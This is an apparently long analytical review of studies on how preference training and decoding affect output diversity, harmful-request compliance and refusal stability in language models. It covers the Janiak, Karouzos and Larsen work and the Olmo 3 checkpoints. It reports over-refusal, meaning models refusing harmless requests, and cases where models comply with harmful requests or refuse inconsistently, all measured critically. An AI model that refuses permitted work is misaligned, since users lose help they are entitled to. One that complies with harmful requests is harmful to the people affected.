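| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2,465 | harmful | same source |
| BeaverTails | 700 | harmful | different source |
| DataAdvisor | 1,000 | harmful | different source |
| AlpacaFarm | 1,033 | harmless | same source |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | harmless | different source |
| Sequential Instructions | 533 | harmless | harder prompts |
| Reddit summarisation | 1,311 | harmless | different task |

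"Out-of-distribution" is a loose label for the harmful sets. Janiak and colleagues measured how closely the harmless prompts resembled the SFT training prompts, but give no such figures for BeaverTails or DataAdvisor. They concede that a clean split is hard to define because safety datasets span so many domains. BeaverTails also has the same publisher as PKU-SafeRLHF.

The judge, a much larger model (Llama-3.1-70B), compared each response with a reference answer and rated it better, equal or worse on several criteria, including false acceptance and false refusal. To check the judge, three annotators rated four models' answers to 160 prompts, giving 1,920 ratings. They agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on false acceptances and 100% on false refusals, but only 63.2% on conciseness.

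These agreement rates may overstate the judge's reliability. The annotators rated outputs from four larger open models, including the judge itself, but none from the 7B models under study. Janiak and colleagues don't report how often those four gave harmful answers. If harmful answers were rare, a judge that called everything safe would also have agreed with the annotators most of the time. Janiak and colleagues also compared the judge with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on outputs from the study's own models. On safety, both matched the judge in at least 97.5% of cases. On false refusals, GPT-4o almost always agreed with the judge, but GPT-4o-mini agreed only about half the time. The figures for false acceptance are therefore better supported than those for false refusal.

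### False acceptances, false refusals and diversity

The table gives results at temperature 1.0. The last column averages SBERT diversity over the four harmless test sets.

| Method | False acceptance, BeaverTails | False acceptance, DataAdvisor | False refusal, AlpacaEval | False refusal, Sequential Instructions | SBERT diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.581 | 0.913 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.282 |
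| Best-of-16 | 0.453 | 0.739 | 0.015 | 0.004 | not reported |
| ORPO | 0.416 | 0.458 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.289 |
| KTO | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
| PPO | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.009 | 0.279 |
| DPO | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.264 |

(For SFT on Sequential Instructions, the paper prints 0.09 in one place and 0.009 in another. The smaller value fits better with the 0.013 found at low temperature.)

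These differences were much smaller on familiar harmful prompts. The false acceptance rates of the four preference-trained models ranged from 0.015 (DPO) to 0.085 (ORPO) on PKU-SafeRLHF, and from 0.020 to 0.458 on DataAdvisor. ORPO and KTO had learned to refuse the kind of request they were trained on, but much of that did not generalize to DataAdvisor.

SFT, best-of-16, ORPO and KTO did worse on DataAdvisor than on BeaverTails, while PPO and DPO did much better. PPO and DPO are too close to rank on DataAdvisor, where PPO gave harmful answers to about 20 of the 1,000 prompts and DPO to about 24. The difference is clearer on BeaverTails, where DPO gave about 77 harmful answers out of 700 and PPO about 125. Janiak and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the prompts, so the intervals don't capture how much the results would change if they trained each model again.

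False refusals were rare, and the highest rate was PPO's 5.2% on AlpacaEval. But the harmless sets consist mainly of ordinary instructions, and models tend to refuse too much when a harmless question sounds dangerous, such as which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. The low rates are weak evidence of how the models would answer such questions.

### Do the narrower models refuse more reliably?

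SFT has more varied outputs than KTO or DPO and gives far more harmful answers, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of diversity. The SFT model had no safety data and the others did, which is enough to explain the difference in refusals. Janiak and colleagues chose this design to measure the effect of adding safety preferences.

The four preference methods can be compared more fairly because they share their training data and starting model. KTO had the least varied outputs, yet its false acceptance rate on DataAdvisor was about 17 times PPO's. PPO's outputs were almost as varied as SFT's. When the preference methods are compared in pairs, the model with less varied outputs has the lower average false acceptance rate across BeaverTails and DataAdvisor in four of the six pairs, compared with three expected by chance.

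ORPO does fit the inference, since it had the most varied outputs of the four and the most false acceptances. But its cross-entropy term could explain both results. This term is a forward KL, which favours covering all the preferred responses, so it may keep outputs varied. Janiak and colleagues suggest that it also causes ORPO's weak generalisation on safety. If both explanations are right, narrowing ORPO's outputs would not by itself make it safer.

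Answer length may also affect the diversity scores. On the three instruction sets, DPO and KTO had the lowest SBERT scores and were also the least concise. Longer answers to the same question may have more similar embeddings because they make the same points. On the Reddit summaries, where the judge rated the methods about equally concise, the order changed. PPO was the least diverse at 0.340, followed by KTO at 0.346, DPO at 0.362 and SFT at 0.370.

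The most important gap is that the study measured diversity only on harmless prompts. It did not measure how much the responses to a harmful request differed in wording or meaning, so the inference remains untested for harmful requests. A model could write varied poems and refuse every harmful request with the same sentence, or the reverse.

PPO's results count against the stronger claim that a model must become less diverse to become safe. Its SBERT diversity was higher than SFT's on AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, level on Sequential Instructions and lower only on the Reddit summaries, while its false acceptances on DataAdvisor fell from 91% to 2%. Janiak and colleagues summarise their results as showing that every method except ORPO reduces diversity, which is too strong for PPO. PPO's results also contrast sharply with the collapse in diversity that Kirk and colleagues found in summaries,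 but the PPO model here was not trained to summarise, and Kirk and colleagues also saw no clear loss on instruction following.

The differences among methods depend on the base model. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2, without PPO or best-of-16. There KTO was the safest, with false acceptance rates of 0.169 on BeaverTails and 0.158 on DataAdvisor. DPO's rates were 0.424 and 0.421, which means it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of DataAdvisor prompts, compared with 2.4% on LLaMA-7B. ORPO was again the weakest of the three, at 0.476 and 0.598. (Two entries for the SFT version appear to be swapped, since it is listed as falsely accepting 0.4% of BeaverTails prompts and falsely refusing 60.3% of harmless ones.) Janiak and colleagues write that the trade-offs are consistent across both models, but this doesn't hold for DPO and KTO in their figures. Without SBERT scores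 for Qwen2, we can't tell whether KTO was also the least diverse there.

### What temperature changes

Temperature gives a cleaner test because the weights and training data stay the same. At 0.1, sampling is close to greedy. If a model's choice between refusing and complying depends on one token, odds of 2 to 1 at temperature 1.0 become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, at 0.1. Janiak and colleagues ran every model at both temperatures, and SBERT diversity was two to four times as high at 1.0. That difference is far larger than the difference between any two training methods at the same temperature.

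False acceptance rates changed little. For the five models that answer directly, the largest increase was 2.6 percentage points, for ORPO on BeaverTails, and more than half of the rates fell slightly. DPO's rates fell from 0.126 to 0.110 on BeaverTails and from 0.026 to 0.024 on DataAdvisor. In this study, making a policy nearly deterministic through decoding did not generally make it safer.

A low temperature amplifies whatever a model already tends to do with a prompt, so it removes rare mistakes but reinforces common ones. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model tended to comply, so lowering the temperature could not help. PPO tended to refuse, and a low temperature cut its rare harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.4%. It also cut PPO's false refusals on AlpacaEval from 5.2% to 0.9%.

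These rates are averages over prompts. An average of 10% could mean that one prompt in ten always gets a harmful answer, or that every prompt gets one 10% of the time. Distinguishing the two cases requires sampling each prompt repeatedly.

Best-of-16 benefited most from the higher temperature. Its false acceptance rate fell from 0.540 to 0.453 on BeaverTails and from 0.881 to 0.739 on DataAdvisor. Variety improves safety when a filter is applied afterwards, because the reward model has nothing to choose between if the 16 candidates are almost identical. But the gain was much smaller than it could have been. If the SFT model had an independent 8.7% chance of refusing each DataAdvisor request on every draw, at least one of the 16 responses would be a refusal 77% of the time, and a reward model that always ranked refusals highest would reduce false acceptance to 23%. The actual figure of 74%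 means that the SFT model almost never refused many of the requests, that the reward model ranked other responses above refusals, or both.

The temperature results also hint at variety among refusals. The judge rated *proactivity*, which is whether a response to a harmful request points out consequences or offers a legitimate alternative. The score rose with temperature for all six methods on all three harmful sets. On DataAdvisor, it rose from 0.557 to 0.747 for DPO and from 0.221 to 0.328 for PPO. Both models refused nearly everything in that set, so most of the change must come from the kind of refusal they gave. Evidently, the models assigned some probability to helpful refusals, but near-greedy decoding suppressed them. DPO and PPO also gave different kinds of refusal despite being equally safe on this set, a difference that a false acceptance rate cannot measure.

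### KL distance and false refusals

For PPO, Janiak and colleagues tuned the KL penalty to β = 0.4 to keep the divergence from the reference below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. They mention the rise in a note on training settings but publish no curve, so its size is unknown.

A likely explanation is that a little over half of the training examples reward the safe response to a harmful request. A policy that is allowed to move far from its reference can get this reward by refusing anything that resembles such a request, including harmless questions with similar wording. The penalty strongly discourages such refusals wherever the reference model would almost never refuse.

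A KL limit of 6 is loose enough to allow dependable refusals, which fits PPO's 2% false acceptance rate, but it also allows many false refusals. If the reference model refuses a request with probability r, a policy that always refuses it has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/r) on that prompt. For r = 0.087, the SFT model's average on DataAdvisor, this minimum is 2.4. Assuming that the paper's figure is in natural-log units per response, a divergence of 6 is enough to make a refusal certain even if the reference refuses only once in 400 tries. If the reference refuses a harmless prompt 1% of the time, a policy can always refuse it with a divergence of only 4.6. The limit of 6 is therefore the point at which this particular combination of model, reward and dataset began to go wrong, and other developers would have to find their own.

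The tuning also makes the methods harder to compare, because it was meant to keep PPO's false refusal rates low, and Janiak and colleagues report no similar adjustment for DPO, KTO or ORPO.

When Kirk and colleagues increased β on the summarisation task, penalising the model more for departing from its reference, the summaries became worse and less diverse. At the theoretical optimum, a higher β should have moved the policy towards the diversity of its reference, an SFT model that was much more diverse than the RLHF model. The paper offers no explanation, but the training runs probably did not reach that optimum. A developer who raises β to reduce false refusals therefore can't assume that diversity will also recover.

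### When collapse is desirable

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that mode collapse might be good for safety. Pretraining minimises the forward KL from human text to the model, which allows the model to produce text that nobody would write. RLHF resembles minimising the reverse KL if one treats human approval as a measure of how probable a response is among humans, so it suppresses such text but may also drop acceptable responses. The argument applies to models used to predict what humans would write, where an output that no human would produce could be dangerous. For that use, it is reasonable to lose some good responses to avoid such outputs.

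For refusals, the argument holds when harmful responses are rare. This was the case for PPO on DataAdvisor, where lowering the temperature removed most of the remaining harmful answers. The argument fails for SFT on the same prompts because the harmful response is the common one. If a model had collapsed into always complying, a filter choosing among 16 of its responses would have no refusal to select.

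*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes, as an example of mode collapse, a model trained to avoid harm that becomes useless because it also refuses innocuous queries. The steep rise in false refusals above a KL divergence of 6 may be the same phenomenon, although Janiak and colleagues did not measure diversity in those runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also warns that collapse takes a model away from the behaviour that the theory of KL-regularised training predicts, which suggests there may be other, less visible departures.

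Whether variety is desirable also depends on whether it reflects uncertainty about a fact or variation in the content requested. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to two medicines being safe to take together. It should tell every user that they are probably safe and explain the doubt. If it instead sampled its answer in proportion to these probabilities, it would tell about nine in ten users "yes" and the rest "no", and none of them would learn how uncertain the answer was. But if a user asks for a hundred fictional patients to test a hospital's software, a model that keeps producing the same middle-aged man fails the task, because the patients should vary in age, sex and illness.

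## Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity during post-training

Developers usually fine-tune a model in several stages, and comparing finished models can't show which stage removed the diversity. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after every stage in one family of models, the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Most developers release only the finished model and keep the training data private. The institute published a copy of the model after each stage (a *checkpoint*) along with the data for that stage, so outsiders can match a drop in diversity to the training that came just before it.

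### Three routes from one base model

All 13 checkpoints descend from one pretrained model, Base, and the other 12 belong to three lineages.

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers trained it with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and then with reinforcement learning.

Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and contained no reasoning traces. Its SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than from Base, so the two lineages are not independent.

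RL-Zero consists of six models trained without SFT or DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to Base, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

The reinforcement learning in all three lineages rewarded answers that a program could check, and it had no KL penalty.

Karouzos and colleagues tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and scored only the final answers, with the reasoning removed. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the 1.0 recommended for Base. This reduced Base's SBERT diversity by about 11%, a small loss compared with those during post-training.

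### Losses stage by stage

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of Base's SBERT diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came at SFT, whereas Instruct's SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of Base's. Instruct's first figure makes its loss look more gradual because it compares the model with Base, not with the model that SFT started from. The most obvious difference between the two SFT stages is the data, since two teachers produce a narrower range of answers than many sources do. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may also be partly due to retraining a model that had already collapsed.

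Instruct's SFT restored more than half of the lost diversity on all three summarisation tasks and most of it on the two harder mathematics sets, but only about an eighth on stories and on contested values. Diversity fell further on IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit) and WildBench (difficult requests from real users). Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more than Instruct at SFT on all 15 tasks, but in their figures Instruct lost more on IFEval and WildBench.

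DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose. In a collapsed model, the preferred and rejected responses both lie close to the dominant mode, so DPO moves little probability between them. This may be right, since DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity (4 points of 38) and more than a third of Instruct's (23 of 62). But the DPO data also differed, as only Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Separating the two explanations would require training each model on the other's pairs, which the study did not do.

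Karouzos and colleagues say in their abstract that data composition determines the collapse. In the body of the paper they say more cautiously that the two vary together, which is as much as one run of each lineage can support. The finished models ended up with nearly the same diversity, so, as they point out, broader data changed when the loss occurred but hardly changed its size. Their advice to draw SFT data from more models is therefore sensible for anyone who stops after SFT, but there is little evidence that it makes a finished model more varied.

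Answer length could explain some of the differences. Karouzos and colleagues say it doesn't, but they base this on comparing average lengths across tasks, not across models.

### How much of the loss comes from reinforcement learning

These results suggest that reinforcement learning is not the only cause of the loss. Think had lost 66% of its diversity before that stage and regained a little during it. When the developers applied reinforcement learning to Base without the earlier stages, the resulting models kept 93% of Base's diversity.

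Most of the RL-Zero models may have kept their diversity because they learned so little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for Base and 93% for Think. In theory, maximising reward without a KL penalty can produce a policy with a single answer, but this describes the end of training, and most of the RL-Zero models were far from that point.

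After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model's success rate on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its SBERT diversity was slightly higher than Base's (0.44 against 0.41). This is better evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially without narrowing its outputs overall. But diversity among the correct solutions fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

The 93% average also includes some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the model trained with general rewards had about half of Base's diversity (0.155 against 0.319). A judge preferred its answers to Base's 77% of the time, the highest rate of the six. Two other RL-Zero models lost nearly as much diversity with little or no gain in quality. In the Instruct lineage, DPO restored 21% of Base's diversity, then reinforcement learning on GSM8K removed 37%.

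Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the KL penalty lets reinforcement learning recover modes that SFT and DPO had suppressed. Think's small recovery fits this, but Instruct went through the same penalty-free stage and lost another 5%. No run included a penalty, so the study can't show what difference one would make.

It also says little about RLHF with a learned reward model, where training can magnify small differences in score between acceptable answers.

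### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

If a model makes many different mistakes, training that removes them will make its answers more alike, so a drop in diversity is not always a loss. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated SBERT diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 responses and once for only the correct ones. If training only removes errors, the first score falls and the second stays the same. If the second also falls, the model has lost variety among its correct responses.

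They report that 83.4% of the fall on IFEval remained among correct answers. The figure was 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The first two don't follow from the scores they publish, at least if one simply compares Base with the finished models:

| Task and model | All answers, Base → final | Correct answers, Base → final | Share of the fall that remains |
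|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Think | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| IFEval, Instruct | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP, Think | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |
| MBPP, Instruct | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval, Instruct | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On MBPP, 38% is the share of Instruct's fall that came from removing errors, so the paper may have swapped the two parts. On either calculation, most of the fall on IFEval is real narrowing, and most of the fall on HumanEval comes from removing errors. The MBPP result is in doubt, but if the table is right, the finished models also lost much of their variety among correct programs.

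The comparison is weaker on hard tasks because the second score includes a prompt only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. Only 18% of Base's HumanEval answers were correct in this analysis, so its score probably reflects the easier problems, while Instruct's covers many harder ones. Harder problems may allow more varied solutions, which would hide some of the narrowing.

Narrowing among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised Base's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%. Think had little room to improve, and its answers were too alike for a vote to correct many errors. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

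A similar split would be useful for safety. Training on harmful requests should remove harmful answers, but it may also narrow the range of safe ones. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 40% of the time, refuses curtly 30% of the time and gives a helpful refusal 30% of the time. If the distance between two responses is 0 when they are of the same kind and 1 when they are not, the expected distance between two random responses is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.66. Among the safe responses alone, it is 0.50.

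One round of training might leave an even mixture of the two refusals. Overall diversity would then fall to 0.50, but diversity among safe responses wouldn't change, so the whole fall would come from removing harmful answers. A different round might leave only the curt refusal. Overall diversity and diversity among safe responses would then both fall to zero, and lost diversity among safe responses would account for about three-quarters of the overall fall (0.50 out of 0.66). The two trained models would have the same false acceptance rate, and an overall diversity score would not explain why one model lost more diversity than the other.

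Karouzos and colleagues did not measure this. None of their 15 tasks tests refusals, and they did not label responses as harmful or safe. Janiak and colleagues labeled harmful answers but scored diversity only on harmless prompts.

### Contested questions and suppressed reasoning

PRISM is a collection of prompts, including many questions on which people's values differ. Think's diversity on it fell by 78%, from 0.408 to 0.091. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think's two teachers, which could not represent the range of views these questions call for. But Instruct, which had broader data, ended at 0.090. Relying on two teachers may explain why Think had already lost 75% of its diversity after SFT, but it can't fully explain why both models ended near 0.09.

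It is also unclear how much of the loss matters. A judge preferred Think's answers to Base's about 94% of the time, so some of Base's variety must have been poor writing, and PRISM has no answer key for filtering it out. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise that SBERT diversity also can't show which views a model has stopped expressing. A model that fairly describes the same three positions in every answer would score close to zero, while one that argues for a randomly chosen position each time would score much higher, even though each reader would see only one side.

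To test whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' responses uniform, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each response, which made the models answer immediately. Diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM and barely changed on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 18 points. They conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the trained weights and that users can't undo it by switching the reasoning off.

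Suppressing the reasoning restored diversity on the summarisation tasks, so the paper's claim that diversity never recovered is too strong. On TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to Base's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220. But the summaries also became much worse. The share that a judge preferred to human-written references fell from 38% to 13% on TL;DR and from 98% to 50% on the news articles, so much of the restored diversity was probably among bad summaries. Diversity was also measured only on the final answers, so we can't tell whether the reasoning itself was varied.

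### How RLHF got the blame

The association between RLHF and mode collapse goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous janus, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post examines text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF".

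janus then learned that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. The method turned out to be fine-tuning on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. The best-known example of collapse from RLHF was therefore a case of supervised training, although the observations themselves still stood.

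A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The model did not show the preference for 97, and on a handful of prompts the base model's outputs were not consistently more varied than those of the fine-tuned models. The post argues that this makes sense because RLHF includes a KL penalty and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. A later note acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed lower entropy after RLHF.

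The follow-up measured next-token entropy, and one commenter objected that this could miss a loss of diversity. The commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than its predecessor's. An earlier OpenAI model, trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, had steered every story towards a wedding party. Such a model can have many choices at each word and still always reach the same ending. The Olmo 3 results support this objection. On open-ended tasks, the finished models' content was more similar than Base's but their wording was more varied, so a measure based on tokens or phrases would have missed the loss of diversity.

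Later studies disagree about which post-training stage reduces diversity. Karouzos and colleagues cite O'Mahony and colleagues, who trace the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and other work that attributes it to DPO for stories and SFT for reasoning. Olmo 3's results on story prompts don't fit the explanations based on the reward step or DPO. Think lost 56% of Base's diversity at SFT and only 7% afterwards, and Instruct was already 49% below Base after SFT. These studies used different models and data, so their findings can all be right for their own cases. A result about which stage causes collapse should therefore not be applied to a model with a different training history.

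### Narrow data and lost alternatives

If SFT copies the diversity of its data, it should be able to increase diversity as well as reduce it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this in September. They measure the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C(π) = Σ π(y)²

The ratio R is the model's C divided by the target population's C. An R above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and an R below 1 means it is too varied. If people split evenly between two answers, their C is 0.50. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and the other 10% has a C of 0.82, so R is 1.64.

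Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. For human solutions to programming problems, they measured similarity between programs instead of exact matches, and R started between 0.74 and 1.64. Some models were therefore too varied at first (R below 1), and fine-tuning moved R towards 1 from both above and below.

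They also prove that the gap between the two values of C is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the target to the model. SFT minimises this divergence, so a model that fits its data well enough must also match the data's diversity. The bound can be loose. In the example with two answers, the divergence is 0.51, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.71, but the actual gap is 0.32.

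This helps to explain why Think lost diversity during SFT. The target was the output of two teachers, so a model that learned it perfectly would still have produced a narrow range of outputs. In the surveys, thousands of people answered the same question, and few safety datasets contain anything similar. If every harmful request in a dataset is paired with the same refusal, C for the target is close to 1, and training on more of the same data will only make the model more uniform.

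A narrow range of outputs may still be harmless if users can get something else by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer distinguish a model's default view from its *steerability*, the ability to adopt another view on request. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each favouring one of two competing cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to a group. They trained models from three families to favour one side at a time.

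With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training data. As training continued, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and weaker regularisation towards the starting model reduced steerability further. The common factor across the three methods was the one-sided data.

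In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the collapsed versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 models only on questions about which answer matched a given view. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their default view. Part of the gain may come from the wording of these questions, which closely resembled the steering instructions. The models' ability to argue for the other side in their own words declined more slowly than their ability to choose its answer from a list, so the multiple-choice results may exaggerate the early damage.

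The PRISM prompts did not specify a particular view, so the 78% fall applies only to Think's default responses. It doesn't show whether Think can still argue for the views that no longer appear in those responses. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could check this by running the steering test after each stage.

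## Refusals tested under repeated sampling

Janiak and colleagues averaged their false acceptance rates over prompts, so the rates can't show whether a model treats the same request the same way each time. Larsen (2026) tested this in *The Instability of Safety* by giving four open models the same 876 harmful requests twenty times each.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. The requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), without the extra text that attackers add to get round refusals. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five random seeds at each temperature, giving 70,080 responses in total. A seed is the starting number for the random draws, so changing it amounts to sampling again. Another language model, the judge, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer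 (limited information with caveats) or compliance. The figures below are from the version revised in October 2026 and, unless stated otherwise, use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

### How often the label changes

Larsen's *Safety Stability Index* is the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label:

SSI = max(refusals, partial answers, compliant answers) / N

N, the number of responses per prompt, is 20. One request for copyrighted content drew 11 partial answers, 7 compliant ones and 2 refusals, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The *flip rate* is the percentage of prompts that received more than one label.

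| Model | Flips at 0 | Flips at 0.3 | Flips at 0.7 | Flips at 1.0 | Flips, all settings | Responses refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Across all settings, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 7% to 12% were unstable. Most of the prompts that flipped therefore had a clear majority label with a few exceptions. Higher temperatures generally produced more flips, although Qwen3 8B's flip rate barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

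A model's flip rate rises with the number of responses sampled per prompt. If each response to a prompt has a 5% chance of receiving the minority label, five responses will show a flip 23% of the time and twenty will show one 64% of the time. The column for all settings uses twenty responses per prompt and the columns for single temperatures use five, so the higher pooled rates don't by themselves show that changing the temperature changes the decision.

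The instability was concentrated in one kind of request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with an average index of 0.568. The figure was 22% for 118 hacking requests, 20% for 30 misinformation requests and zero for 15 about self-harm. These results appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B, which had about 125 unstable prompts in total when a larger Llama model was the judge, so copyright requests would account for roughly 100 of them. (The counts for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to 132, so either the categories overlap or the figures come from different judges.)

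Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing protected text is harmful. This makes the headline figure less alarming, because a model that responds inconsistently to requests for song lyrics may still reliably refuse requests about weapons. The hacking result is more worrying, since about one in five hacking requests was also unstable.

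### Stability is not safety

The index doesn't distinguish between good and bad labels, as four possible sets of twenty responses show:

| Refusals | Partial answers | Compliant answers | Stability index | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 19 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 5% |

Stability doesn't measure safety, because a model that always complies is perfectly stable, and one that alternates between refusing outright and giving a cautious partial answer is very unstable even if it never says anything dangerous. The last row counts as stable by Larsen's threshold, although a user who asked sixteen times would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

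In the actual models, too, a high refusal rate did not imply stability. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable and refused least often, while Qwen3 8B refused most often and had the highest flip rate across all settings.

Within each model, prompts with more compliance had a lower index (rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70). Larsen takes this as a sign that models respond less consistently to borderline requests. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, however. The index can reach 1 for a prompt with no compliance but only 0.7 for one with 30% compliance. Near-total compliance would also allow a high index, but few prompts had it because these models mostly refused.

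More surprisingly, compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, compared with about 6% over all four temperatures, judging by Larsen's other figures. Larsen warns that samples at higher temperatures may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request. Another possible reason is that low temperatures make the most likely response even more likely. On prompts where that response is compliance, sampling at 1.0 therefore lowers the average rate of harmful answers, even as it increases the number of prompts that get at least one.

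### Why greedy runs disagree

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the five seeds at temperature 0 should have produced identical text. The text was identical on 73.4% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of these differences didn't affect the decision. Llama's wording varied on 233 prompts, but the label changed on only about 45.

Some of the label changes came from the judge, Haiku. Larsen looked at prompts whose five greedy responses were exactly the same, so any difference in their labels had to be judge error. Haiku gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips were therefore judge errors. If the same error rate (5.8%) applied to all 876 prompts, judge noise would produce mixed labels on about 51 of them, so it could explain much of that model's flip rate at temperature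 0. Larsen ran Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably increased the noise.

The differences in the text itself come from computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum can change its result. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result each time. The post rejects, for language models, the common explanation that results vary because a GPU runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order.

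The post attributes the problem to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software divides up long sums differently depending on the number of requests, so a user's result can depend on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a similar fix for another piece of model-serving software, also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of the problem.

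To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the three operations that involve long sums with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. With these versions, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Even after some optimisation, a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

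Larsen suggests settings that force the GPU software to use deterministic algorithms. If the batching explanation is right, these settings may not be enough, because a deterministic operation can still give different results at different batch sizes. A clean replication would need batch-invariant arithmetic and a judge that always gives the same label to the same text.

### Disagreement between judges

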